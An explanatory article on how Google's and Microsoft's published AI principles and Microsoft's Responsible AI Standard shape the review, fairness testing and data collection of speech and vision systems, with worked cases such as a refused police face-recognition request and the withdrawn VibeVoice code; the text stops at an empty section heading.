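# How Company AI Principles Shape Research on Speech and Vision Models

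## Company AI principles and the rules built under them

AI principles are short public statements of the values and limits that a company says govern its work on artificial intelligence. Google and Microsoft both published theirs in 2018. An engineer cannot tell from a sentence about fairness which speakers to test or how many errors to accept, so Microsoft also wrote a responsible AI standard, a much longer internal rulebook that turns the principles into requirements for teams. It is the main published example of such a rulebook. These rules matter a good deal to people who build systems that recognise or generate speech, faces and images, because those systems are trained on recordings and images of other people.

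### What speech and vision systems do

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. A system trained on many recordings predicts the most likely sequence of words in new audio. Engineers score it by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke. If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong and drops another, the rate is 20%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%. Text-to-speech (TTS) generates spoken audio from text. Voice cloning is text-to-speech in a particular person's voice, and recent systems need only a few seconds of recording to do it. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), an open-source research project, includes a model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers in one pass.

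Vision systems work on images and video. Some describe pictures, and others generate them from written descriptions. Face recognition matches a face to an identity, and its two forms carry different risks. A phone that unlocks for its owner checks one claimed identity, while a camera system that compares a passer-by with a database searches among many. A false match in such a search can point to somebody who never asked the system to identify them.

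Unlike most other data, voices and faces identify a person and are very hard to change. They are also easy to collect without asking. Microsoft's *Use cases for Speech to text*, a guide for customers of its speech recogniser, treats any audio of a person speaking as personal information and warns that a microphone meant for one user may pick up other people nearby. Software can now imitate voices and faces too. Microsoft sells Custom Neural Voice, a service that makes a synthetic voice nearly identical to the original. AT&T used it for a Bugs Bunny attraction in a store, but Microsoft conceded that it is easy to imagine someone using it to impersonate a speaker and deceive listeners.

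### Google's seven objectives and four exclusions

Google's principles followed a dispute with its own staff. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop work on Project Maven, a military project to assess video footage from drones, as Digital Trends reported. Google published its principles on 7 June 2018 and called them "concrete standards" for its research, its products and its business decisions. Google listed seven objectives. AI should:

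1. "Be socially beneficial." Google proceeds where it believes the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.
2. "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias," above all bias tied to characteristics such as race, gender, nationality or ability.
3. "Be built and tested for safety," with monitoring after deployment in appropriate cases.
4. "Be accountable to people," who should have ways to give feedback, get an explanation and appeal.
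5. "Incorporate privacy design principles," including an opportunity for notice and consent.
6. "Uphold high standards of scientific excellence." This includes sharing knowledge by publishing research.
7. "Be made available for uses that accord with these principles."

In the seventh objective of its AI principles, Google promised to consider how close a technology is to a harmful use, whether others already offer it, how large its effect will be, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something for one customer.

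The company then named four kinds of application it would not design or deploy: technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people; surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"; and technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These exclusions are less strict than they look. Under the one on overall harm, Google may still proceed where there is a material risk if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks and it adds safety constraints. The one on surveillance covers only surveillance that goes beyond certain norms, which Google did not specify. It does not rule out face recognition or the automatic transcription of intercepted calls. ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, complained in its analysis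 *Google* of vague language, too little accountability and an ill-defined approach to the excluded applications, among other things. Google's *AI Principles*, a PDF edition of the same text, adds that the list of exclusions "may evolve", and Google rewrote the principles in 2025.

For speech researchers, the harder problem is probably a conflict between two of the objectives. A cheaper method of cloning voices could help fraudsters as well as patients who have lost the ability to speak. The objective on scientific excellence favours publishing the method, while the one on acceptable uses favours withholding it, or at least its code. Google did not rank the two, so somebody has to decide case by case.

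### Microsoft's six principles

Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* traces the company's principles to a set from 2016. The six it still uses appeared in Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018): fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's current web page, *Principles and approach*, states each in a single sentence. It says that AI systems should treat all people fairly, perform reliably and safely, be secure and respect privacy, empower everyone whatever their background, and be understandable, and that people should be accountable for them.

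Few people would object to these sentences, but hardly any team could tell whether it had met them. Unlike Google's document, the list doesn't name any forbidden applications. Microsoft put its limits in the Responsible AI Standard, a document under the principles that requires teams to check their systems against a set of "Restricted Uses". The company launched the first version internally in 2019 and published the second in June 2022.

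When Microsoft released the second version of its Standard, it explained that each principle breaks down into goals, and each goal into requirements, which are steps a team must take. In practice, the team first completes an impact assessment, a written form that records what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could do harm. Reviewers then approve the form. Later, the team sets targets, called release criteria, and checks the system against them before release. It then writes documentation for customers.

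### Following fairness down the chain

Microsoft (2022) divided fairness into three goals. Systems should give different demographic groups a similar quality of service. Systems that allocate things like jobs, loans or housing should keep disparities in outcomes small. Systems that describe or depict people should avoid stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group.

The quality-of-service goal draws heavily on Microsoft's experience with speech recognition. In March 2020, an academic study found that speech-to-text products from across the industry had error rates for some Black and African American speakers that were nearly double those for white speakers. Microsoft admitted that its tests before release had not properly accounted for how people from different backgrounds and regions talk. It brought in a sociolinguist, set out to collect more varied recordings, and made the same approach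 part of the Standard.

A team building a speech recogniser now starts with the impact assessment. The team names the groups at risk of worse service, given the system's purpose and where people will use it. It must consider both groups that share one feature, such as older speakers, and combinations, such as older women with a particular regional accent. Microsoft's template has a table with a row for each group of people affected and columns for the benefits and harms to them. Microsoft's guide to the form lists the fairness questions among the parts that need teamwork. The team must finish the assessment early and get the reviewers' approval before development starts. It reopens the form at least once a year and whenever it adds a use or moves to a new release stage.

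Each division's compliance process determines who the reviewers are. Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI joins the review of sensitive uses, which are those that could seriously affect a person's life opportunities, safety or human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Council at the top, under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

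Next the team checks whether its data sets include enough of the groups it has named, and collects more data where they do not. For each measure, the team then writes down any minimum level of performance that every group should get, and the largest difference between groups that it will accept. Microsoft leaves these figures to the team, which may state the difference in absolute or relative terms. That choice can decide whether a system passes. In an invented example, a team accepts a word error rate of at most 15% for any group and a gap of at most 3 percentage points. A recogniser with error rates of 4% for one group and 7% for another passes, although the second group gets 75% more errors, a disparity not far from the one in the 2020 study. The same recogniser would fail if the team had chosen a relative limit of 25%.

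If the system misses a target, the team must reconsider its design, including the training data and the model's training objective. Microsoft concedes that improving results for one group may appear to affect overall performance and that it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs". It tells teams to consult a lawyer. The team may also record "justifiable factors" that explain a remaining gap; the Standard's examples are background noise for speech and image resolution for faces. The team must also tell customers which groups may get less than the minimum and which gaps may exceed the limit.

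That last duty implies that a team can release a system that misses its own targets, and nothing in the quality-of-service goal forbids this. The release criteria are therefore weaker than their name suggests, because a team that misses a target only has to explain the shortfall. Still, having to publish the shortfall gives the team a reason to fix it.

The speech-to-text guide for customers is a Transparency Note, Microsoft's name for the documentation that the Standard requires for a platform service. In a 2024 copy, Microsoft sets a figure for general accuracy. It considers a new model for deployment only if the word error rate falls by at least 5% relative to the model in use, for example from 10% to 9.5%. It gives no such figure for fairness. It tests each version to make sure there is no "large gap" in performance, but doesn't define "large", and says more detailed results are "coming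 soon". On a separate page, *Speech-to-text fairness information*, Microsoft describes an assessment by age and gender, designed with outside sociolinguists. That page does not name race, the subject of the 2020 finding, as one of the groupings.

Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) documents a newer speech recogniser that covers 25 languages. The company reports word error rates on a multilingual benchmark and promises consistent accuracy across accents. The card does not break down results by speakers' age, gender or ethnicity. Microsoft may well have run such tests, but the card gives customers little help in judging whether the old gap has closed.

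### How far the rules reach into research

Microsoft's 2022 Standard is unclear about whether it binds a researcher with a prototype and no customers. The company introduced it as "product development requirements" and expects a team to write the impact assessment when "defining the product vision". Many later steps consist of giving customers information. But nine of the Standard's 17 goals apply to "All AI systems" without further condition, and no clause either includes research or exempts it. A prototype on a laboratory server is surely an AI system, so a literal reading would require its makers to write an impact assessment before they begin.

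Microsoft's later reports fit a narrower reading, in which the duty applies once someone plans a release. Microsoft wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that its reviews before deployment covered every release of Phi, its family of small language models, and every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service. By 2026 Microsoft had rebuilt the Standard, with separate core requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. A model can therefore fall under the rules before anyone has made a product out of it, but it is still unclear whether the rules cover a model that never leaves the laboratory.

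VibeVoice does not fit either reading well. Microsoft released the long-form text-to-speech model for research on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it removed the code because it had found people using the tool in ways that did not match its stated purpose, and it cited responsible use of AI as one of its guiding principles. The principle therefore affected a research project, but eleven days after the release. In the removal notice, Microsoft did not cite the Standard or say whether anyone had reviewed the model before release.

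Google was more explicit. It had named research in the 2018 text, and a year later, in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, it described its AI work as ranging "from publishing research to launching commercial APIs" (interfaces that let other companies' software use a service). It said it assessed each project against the full set of principles. One of its three worked examples was an academic paper on a text-to-speech system that could adapt to a new voice with little data. The reviewers considered whether publication might cause overall harm, and whether the method would make voices of some ages, accents or genders easier to copy than others. They cleared the paper, but Google decided not to release the models or the code for building them from arbitrary recordings. The example is good evidence that the review process could cover a paper, but it gives little indication of how often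 it did, since Google counted "hundreds" of reviewed projects that year without saying how many were research. The company's stated scope has not changed since, and *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) still lists research first among the things that the principles guide.

Sony and IBM, which also have speech and vision laboratories, both issued AI principles in 2018. Sony's guidelines apply to employees who conduct AI research and development as well as those who use AI, and they include privacy, fairness and transparency. IBM's principles are more general: AI should augment human intelligence, data and insights belong to their creator, and technology should be transparent and explainable. The creator of a voice recording could arguably be either the speaker or the person who recorded it.

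### Company rules, law and conference rules

Companies write these rules, can change them, and judge whether their own teams have complied, but they cannot waive a law passed by a legislature. In 2022 Microsoft defended its Standard partly on the ground that laws were "lagging behind". That is less true now that the EU's AI Act is moving into enforcement and a California law, AB 2013, requires transparency about training data. Before the California law took effect, Microsoft published data summaries for the models within its scope, including the image generator MAI-Image-1. It also analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rebuilding the Standard, so an engineer who follows the Standard may be carrying out a legal duty without realising it. Conference organisers decide which papers to accept, and a company's decision about its code does not bind them. ICLR, a leading machine-learning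 conference, accepted the VibeVoice text-to-speech work for an oral presentation at its 2026 meeting, although Microsoft had withdrawn the code in September 2025.

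## Deciding whether a project needs a sensitive-use review

A large company has far more AI projects than its ethicists and lawyers can examine closely, so it has to sort them first. At Microsoft, the team that builds a system does most of the sorting while filling in the impact assessment, which reviewers must approve before development starts. Google has relied more on a central group of reviewers who search for risky projects. Either method can miss a dangerous project, and a team that wrongly classes its system as ordinary skips the extra scrutiny.

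### Microsoft's procedure

In its impact assessment guide, Microsoft tells teams to start by listing every use of the system they can think of, even ones that seem absurd. The team then sorts the list. Intended uses are those the team designs and tests for, and each entry names a user, a purpose and a setting. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that the team has not designed or tested for, or that it advises customers to avoid. Misuse includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate abuse.

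Next the team compares every use with a list of restricted uses. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines these as uses with specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment, so they are not always forbidden. The Office of Responsible AI changes the list from time to time, and a team has to check the current version whenever it completes or reviews an assessment.

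The team then answers yes or no to three triggers. Microsoft words them on the form roughly as follows:

- **Legal position or life opportunities:** use or misuse of the system could affect a person's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, or the terms on which they get these things.
- **Injury:** use or misuse could result in significant physical or psychological injury to a person.
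- **Human rights:** use or misuse could restrict, infringe upon or undermine a person's ability to realise their human rights.

A single yes is enough to require a review, a Microsoft representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The team must then report the system to the Office of Responsible AI "as early as possible" and meet any further requirements the review produces. Microsoft's central staff also help evaluate the risks of these systems, which they don't do for every product. At least once a year, the team checks the system against both sets of definitions again, because the system, its uses or the list may have changed.

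The words "could" and "misuse" make these triggers very broad. In what seems to be an older version, Microsoft asked whether a system might "directly result in the denial" of important services, or significantly restrict a person's freedom. A speech recogniser that garbles the recorded job interviews of applicants with strong accents doesn't directly deny anyone a job, but it could affect their employment, so it meets the newer trigger but arguably not the older one.

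Microsoft's worked example shows how broadly the wording can be read. An imaginary team builds a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds and schedule nurses. The team lists five uses and finds all of them sensitive, including scheduling nurses' shifts. On that reading, a lot of ordinary workplace software would also count as sensitive.

In its 2026 report, Microsoft refers to "foreseeable use or misuse", which lets a team leave out far-fetched cases, though people will disagree about what is foreseeable. Microsoft also gives an example for each trigger. A system that prioritises access to healthcare affects life opportunities, and a safety alert system in a factory could lead to injury. For human rights, the example is a computer vision system in a public space that could restrict the right to assembly. This example covers more than face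 recognition, as a camera that only tracks how a crowd moves could also help police break up a protest.

### The police request that Microsoft refused

The best-documented sensitive-use review concerns face recognition for police. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organisations, describes a law enforcement agency that wanted the technology for traffic stops, faster prison check-in, and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee entered all three uses into a central submission tool. The case then went to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who links colleagues with the central governance staff.

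A Champ gathers the facts, works through a guided assessment and checks whether an earlier case settled the question. Here the Champ and the Office of Responsible AI decided to send all three uses to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, part of Aether, an internal committee that advised Microsoft's senior leaders on AI. Particularly hard cases could go on to the full committee and then to the senior leaders.

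The working group decided each use separately. It would not support using the technology in the traffic stops, which it considered premature because nobody could yet limit the harm from its mistakes. It allowed a proof of concept inside the prisons on the condition that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

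Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had described what seems to be the same refusal in April 2019. According to Claims Journal (2019), Smith said that a California agency wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to check anyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities more often than other people, because the system had learned mostly from pictures of men and white people. The company also turned down a deal to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political freedom, had deemed not free. It agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, which it considered a more limited environment.

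The accounts of the traffic stops differ in ways that matter for triage. On the training page, Microsoft first describes the use as checking drivers' identities and later as finding "persons of interest". Smith described a search through a database of suspects. Checking a driver against one licence photograph is much less dangerous than searching for that driver among thousands of suspects, and reviewers who had read only about the check might well have approved the use.

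The accounts also disagree about who ended the matter. Smith said that Microsoft had rejected the request, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* lists it among the applications the company declined. According to the training page, Microsoft explained the problems and the customer then decided not to go ahead. This case is the clearest refusal Microsoft has made public, yet a clerk could record it as a withdrawal by the customer.

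Microsoft continued to judge police requests one at a time until June 2020. Smith then announced that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments before the country had a national law, "grounded in human rights", to govern it. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, noted that the two competitors had announced their own limits in the same week. Microsoft credits the sensitive-use process with helping it conclude that such laws were necessary. That may be true, but the timing suggests that the competitors' announcements also mattered.

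### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft's rebuilt Standard has core requirements, plus scenario requirements that apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means identifying the capabilities and uses that need extra assessment.

Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy, a set of scenario requirements, could cover speech projects that the old triggers might have missed. It applies to systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember the user between sessions. For example, the makers of a companion with a warm synthetic voice now have to guard against users becoming emotionally entangled with it. In 2022 they would have had to recognise for themselves that it might cause "significant psychological injury".

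The new Standard also has a chapter on AI that Microsoft deploys but did not build, and it sets out the company's responsibilities when Microsoft builds a custom system for a customer. The police request was for this kind of custom work.

Microsoft also changed how it assigns requirements to generative AI projects. An employee now answers a few factual questions about the project, and software assigns requirements based on the answers. Microsoft added quality checks to ensure the results fit the project. Its description does not include the questions, but factual ones should be easier to answer. An engineer who doesn't know whether a system could "undermine" somebody's human rights can still say whether it generates speech in a real person's voice, and an auditor can check that answer later.

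Factual questions only reveal risks that somebody thought of in advance. Microsoft set up an Emerging Technologies program in 2025 to examine capabilities that its formal policies may not yet cover, which should help. The questionnaire may also miss some vision projects, because Microsoft describes it as part of its generative AI reviews. A camera system that counts people isn't generative AI, so its developers may never see the questionnaire and would still have to judge for themselves whether the three triggers apply.

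### Google's procedure from 2018 to 2020

Google had its first review structure in place by December 2018, six months after it published its principles. It described three groups. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its applications. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including any that affected several products.

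Reviewers considered the best and worst possible outcomes, how likely and severe each was, and how many people it would affect. Most of the early cases passed. The reviewers required changes to some projects, including research on visual speech recognition, which works out what people are saying from their lip movements. Google had the researchers explain how the work could help people and what the model could not do. The company also held back a few products, including a general-purpose face recognition service.

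Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes two ways cases reached the reviewers. Any employee could ask for a review of a product, a research paper, a partnership or an idea. The reviewers also searched upcoming projects, including research and customer deals, and picked out risky ones for a formal review. The search was probably more important, since a team that sees nothing wrong with its project is unlikely to ask for advice. Google's cloud business had two further committees, one for custom deals with customers and one for AI products in development.

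For each case, the reviewers looked for similar ones in a library of past decisions. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, likens this to case law. The reviewers and the project team then agreed on changes, and managers approved them as part of the development plan. If a decision was difficult, the executive council could order major changes or stop the project.

Precedents save time and help similar projects get similar treatment. For instance, after several text-to-speech projects reached the executive council, the council set one policy for the whole company. But precedents in this field go out of date quickly. A decision about a system that needs hours of studio recordings is a poor guide to one that can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. Google said it revisited its past cases regularly, but outsiders can't read the library of cases, so they can't tell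 whether Google kept it current.

Face Match, a feature of the Nest Hub Max home display, is an example of a project that Google allowed to go ahead with safeguards after a review. The device recognises members of a household so that it can show each person their own calendar and reminders. The main worry was that people would find the camera intrusive in their homes. Google left the feature off by default, let users delete their face data at any time, and kept the matching on the device after setup. It also tested the model repeatedly for bias by gender and skin tone. Google was similarly cautious when it later offered businesses a face recognition service, which it limited to recognising celebrities.

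### What Google describes now

Google has moved its reviewers several times since then. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reported that the central team had grown and had joined the company's Office of Compliance and Integrity. According to OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, the team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, and its founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left the role in early 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that 90% of the team went to the trust and safety department. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

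Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a process built around launches. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through Google's launch software, reviews by a central group of risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. A council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people in most kinds of intellectual work.

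Reviewing models at launch probably suits a company that releases them every few weeks, because a product can't launch unnoticed. It's less clear what happens to work that never launches. In 2020, a researcher with a new lip-reading method and no product plans could still expect the reviewers to find the project. A launch review alone would not cover papers and prototypes, though Google may well have other checks for them.

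The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The arrangement is not entirely new, since the earlier review team had also been part of global affairs.

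### Two invented projects

Suppose a research team builds a model that can speak in anyone's voice after hearing ten seconds of it. The intended use is to help patients who are about to lose their speech, so that they can later type sentences at home and hear a tablet speak them in their old voice. The team lists advertising as an unsupported use. Under misuse, it writes that a criminal could use a son's voice in a call to his mother and claim to have kidnapped him, and that someone could forge a recording of a colleague making a racist remark.

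Few reviewers would dispute that the kidnapping call meets the injury trigger. The forged remark could cost the colleague a job, so it also meets the trigger for life opportunities as Microsoft now words it. A reviewer used to the older wording might object that the employer, not the model, directly denies the colleague the job. The model also raises an obvious human rights concern about privacy, since it can imitate people who never agreed to it. The team should report the project, because meeting any one of these triggers is enough.

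A reviewer could object that criminals already have plenty of voice cloners, so one more makes little difference. This argument has some weight under Google's 2018 principles, because reviewers are supposed to consider whether others already offer the technology. Microsoft's triggers depend on what the system could do, not on what is already available, so the argument belongs in the later discussion of safeguards.

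The decision is harder when the model is only a prototype on a laboratory server and has copied nobody except five consenting colleagues. Some reviewers would want a report now, and they have the better case, because Microsoft asks for reports as early as possible and changing a plan is much easier than recalling a finished model. VibeVoice showed how quickly a research project can run into trouble. Other reviewers would say that no misuse is foreseeable yet because no outsider can reach the model.

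The second project is a camera that counts people on a railway platform. It sends the station the count every few seconds, deletes the images and doesn't recognise faces. If the platform gets too full, staff close the entrance.

The trigger for life opportunities seems not to apply, since the camera's count contains no information about any particular person. The injury trigger is easy to overlook because the camera is meant to make people safer. But if it counts 300 people when there are 500, staff may leave the entrance open and somebody could get crushed. Microsoft's example for this trigger is a safety alert system, which is similar to the camera. A reviewer could object that staff can see the platform and would notice the crowd. Whether the trigger applies then depends on how much staff rely on the count, which the team may not know until it tests the camera at a station.

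Reviewers would disagree most about human rights. One might argue that the camera counts people just as a turnstile does, and nobody considers a turnstile a threat to free assembly. Another might reply that, unlike a turnstile, the camera could start recognising faces after a software update, and that the police might ask for the counts during a demonstration. Both arguments are reasonable for a railway platform. The second is much stronger if the same camera is above a city's main square, where people hold protests, and that case matches Microsoft's example of vision systems in public spaces almost exactly.

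The country where a system would be used also matters. Microsoft turned down the deal in the unnamed capital partly because people there would lose their freedom to assemble, and Google's reviewers used Freedom House's ratings as one guide. Google would also have to decide whether the camera fell under the surveillance exclusion in its 2018 principles. Google's *Responsible AI*, a review of the company's work in 2022, announced an account of how its reviewers assess surveillance concerns in new applications. A form that gives the setting only as "public venues" would not distinguish between a platform, a square and a capital under authoritarian rule.

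### What the published counts leave out

Both companies publish how many reviews they carry out. This shows that people use the review procedures, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the companies count different things.

| Company | Period | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| Google | June to December 2018 | More than 100 reviews |
| Google | 2023 | More than 500 reviews |
| Microsoft | Since 2019 | More than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions |
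| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 sensitive-use submissions |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews |

Microsoft's sensitive-use team is receiving more submissions. If about 450 of the 1,900 came in the latest year, the earlier years averaged roughly 230, so the annual number has about doubled. Either more projects are risky or employees have become better at reporting them, and the totals don't show which. The generative AI reviews outnumber the sensitive-use submissions by more than five to one. The two figures would probably be much closer if reviewers read "could" as broadly as Microsoft did in its hospital example, so people seem to read the triggers more narrowly in practice.

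Microsoft also reports that more than 30% of the latest submissions involved AI agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. Of the custom systems, nearly 21% were for healthcare and life sciences, which comes to fewer than 30 cases. These categories don't show how many projects involved voices or faces, but some did. DIGIT reported that 77% of the cases in 2024 concerned generative AI, and gave the voice features of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, as an example.

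The most important omission is the number of refusals. Microsoft says it has sometimes advised teams not to proceed, and Google said in 2018 that it had held back "a small number" of product uses, but neither gives a figure. Microsoft's published count would be the same whether it had stopped one of the 450 projects or 100 of them. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a rate of zero could mean that reviewers are too lenient or that teams have learned which projects to drop before review.

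The counts also leave out projects that should have gone to review but didn't. Nobody outside the companies knows how many risky projects there are, so the counts can't show what share of risky projects the procedures catch.

### How triage fails, and what an auditor would see

Late forms are the easiest failure to find. Microsoft's template has spaces for the authors, the date of the last update, planned dates for each stage from planning to retirement, and the date each reviewer signed. An auditor could compare the signature dates with the date the team first trained the model. If the reviewers signed a week before release, the team had already collected its recordings and promised the product to customers, so the reviewers could do little except ask for small changes. The template also lets the product manager, who is responsible for finishing the system, confirm that the form is complete.

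A narrow description of use is harder to spot because the form can look in order. Microsoft lets the makers of a general-purpose platform list "one or a few examples" of its uses, and accepts settings as broad as "at work" or "online". Its guide gives opening office doors and greeting people in a bank or hotel lobby as examples for a system that identifies faces. These uses sound harmless, but similar technology could be used to search for suspects at a traffic stop. Teams are supposed to catch such uses when they list unsupported uses and misuses, and Microsoft trains both sales staff and engineers to report sensitive cases. An auditor should compare the form with sales contracts and customers' support requests, which might show that a customer is running a watchlist on a system that reviewers approved only for opening doors.

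The third way a project can escape review is by starting as research. A laboratory might fill in the form for a demonstration and tick the box for technology based on basic research that nobody has yet deployed at scale. A year later, a product team uses the model as a finished component. The researchers expect the product team to do a new assessment, but the product team thinks the researchers have already done one. Someone is supposed to reopen the form at this point, but they first have to notice that the project has reached a new stage. An auditor could find such cases by tracing a model from the laboratory into each product that contains it and looking for a separate assessment at every step. Microsoft keeps inventories of its models and services, which should make the tracing easier.

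An auditor could also estimate how many projects wrongly skip review by checking those that nobody reported. Suppose the teams on 2,000 projects answered no to all three triggers, and the auditor picks 200 of those projects at random and asks independent reviewers to answer the same questions. If the reviewers find six that should have gone to the Office of Responsible AI, the error rate in the sample is 3%, which suggests about 60 missed projects among the 2,000. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 130. The reviewers would also disagree about some cases, as they would about the camera on the platform, so the auditor should have at least two people judge each project and report how often they differed.

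## Collecting and handling recordings and images of people

Once reviewers approve an impact assessment, the team needs data. An image generator can learn from more than a billion pictures, and most of the people in them have never dealt with the company that built it. The published principles call for detailed documentation of the data, but leave open whether anyone has to ask those people for permission first.

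### What Microsoft and Google require

Microsoft's 2022 Standard sets a data governance goal for every AI system. The team starts by defining the data it needs, based on the system's uses, the people it affects and the places where customers will use it. For a speech recogniser in Scottish call centres, that should mean recordings of Scottish callers on ordinary telephone lines. The team then documents how it will collect, label and clean the data. If it wants to use an existing dataset, it has to assess whether the data is sufficient and suitable. Finally, it evaluates every dataset against the needs it defined.

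These are sensible rules for making a system work, but a dataset could meet all of them even if none of the people in it knew it existed. Microsoft's privacy goal is a single sentence that tells teams to follow a separate Microsoft Privacy Standard wherever that standard applies. The document doesn't reproduce the privacy standard, so an outside reader can't tell what it requires of a team that downloads a million faces. The current version of the Standard may be stricter.

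In its privacy objective, Google calls for architectures with privacy safeguards and for "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". In the 2018 text, it also promised an opportunity for notice and consent. Google left those words out when it restated the objectives in 2020, but it shortened the other objectives too, so the omission may mean little. Even in the 2018 text, Google didn't specify whose consent it meant. It could be the customer who sets up a device, or a stranger talking in the background of somebody's video.

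Google has used both opt-in and opt-out in its own products. Face Match is opt-in, but a celebrity who doesn't want Google's celebrity recognition service to recognise them has to find out about it and object.

### The choices a team has to make

A team first has to decide where to get its data. Scraping, or automatically copying material from websites, is the cheapest way to get a lot of it. Scraped pictures are also more varied than pictures taken on request, as Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) concede in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, which presents FHIBE, a set of test photographs that Sony collected with consent. The people in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many vision models did better on it than on scraped test sets. But scraping copies people's pictures without their knowledge, and it can bring in abusive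 or illegal material.

Licensing gives a company permission from whoever owns the pictures or recordings. That greatly reduces the risk of a copyright dispute, but the owner is often a photographer or a website rather than the person in the picture. Public-domain material raises the same problem of consent. Volunteers for LibriVox, a library of free audiobooks, read old books aloud for anyone to use, but somebody who recorded a novel in 2008 could hardly have expected software to learn how to imitate voices from it.

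The last option is to commission the data by paying people to record themselves or take photographs. This is expensive and slow, but the team can write a consent form that explains whether the data is for training a model or only for testing one, whether other companies will get copies, and what could go wrong. These details matter because people can agree to one use and not another. Xiang and colleagues point out that Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, explains how it obtained consent but did not give AI development as a purpose. Agreeing to train a speech model is also different from agreeing to let it copy your voice. In their work on VALL-E, a voice-cloning model, Microsoft's researchers simply assumed that the target speaker had agreed to be copied.

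When someone withdraws consent, a company can easily delete their photograph from its own dataset, but other people may have copied it, and deleting the file doesn't change a model already trained on it. The only sure way to remove the photograph's effect on the model is to retrain the model without it, which few companies would do for one person. A team should therefore tell people before they sign that withdrawal will stop future uses but probably won't undo past ones.

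Withdrawal also complicates the decision about how long to keep personal data. If a participant asks two years later to have their pictures removed, the team may need names and email addresses to identify those pictures, even though privacy would seem to favour deleting such details as soon as possible. Sony dealt with this by storing the names, contact details and signed forms separately from the images. The data goal in Microsoft's 2022 Standard calls for documented procedures but sets no time limit for keeping a recording.

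Finally, the team has to decide whether to compute biometric identifiers. A face recogniser turns a photograph into a list of numbers that it can compare with those from other faces, and a speaker recogniser does something similar with a voice. These numbers make it much easier to find the same person in other photographs or recordings, and several American states regulate them. A team that only wants to transcribe speech doesn't need them and is better off not creating them.

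### Collecting less data about more kinds of people

In 2020, Google identified a conflict between minimising the personal data a company collects and making sure its products are fair to specific groups. This conflict affects all of these choices, and Google gave no general way to resolve it. Microsoft's fairness rules push teams towards collecting more data.

When Xiang and colleagues divided FHIBE's 10,318 images by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. Nine images are far too few to measure a small difference in accuracy, so a team that wanted to compare these combinations of features would need many times more people. Some of the people it needed most would belong to small minorities, and they may have good reasons not to want their faces in a database.

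Teams can reduce this conflict. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, because people's pronouns are more likely to be public already. It made questions about disability and pregnancy optional and published only the totals. Teams can also look for the cause of a problem before they collect anything. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns and traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could make the model less sensitive to hair, which might not require collecting more images of women.

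Some researchers have tried to do without faces. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) credits an audit of the Tiny Images dataset with inspiring two such efforts. The curators of ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled pictures, blurred the faces in it, and another group built PASS, a dataset with no people at all. These datasets work well for training systems to recognise objects such as chairs, but they are no use for face recognition. Blurring faces also doesn't guarantee anonymity, since a tattoo or a birthmark can still identify someone.

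### MS-Celeb-1M

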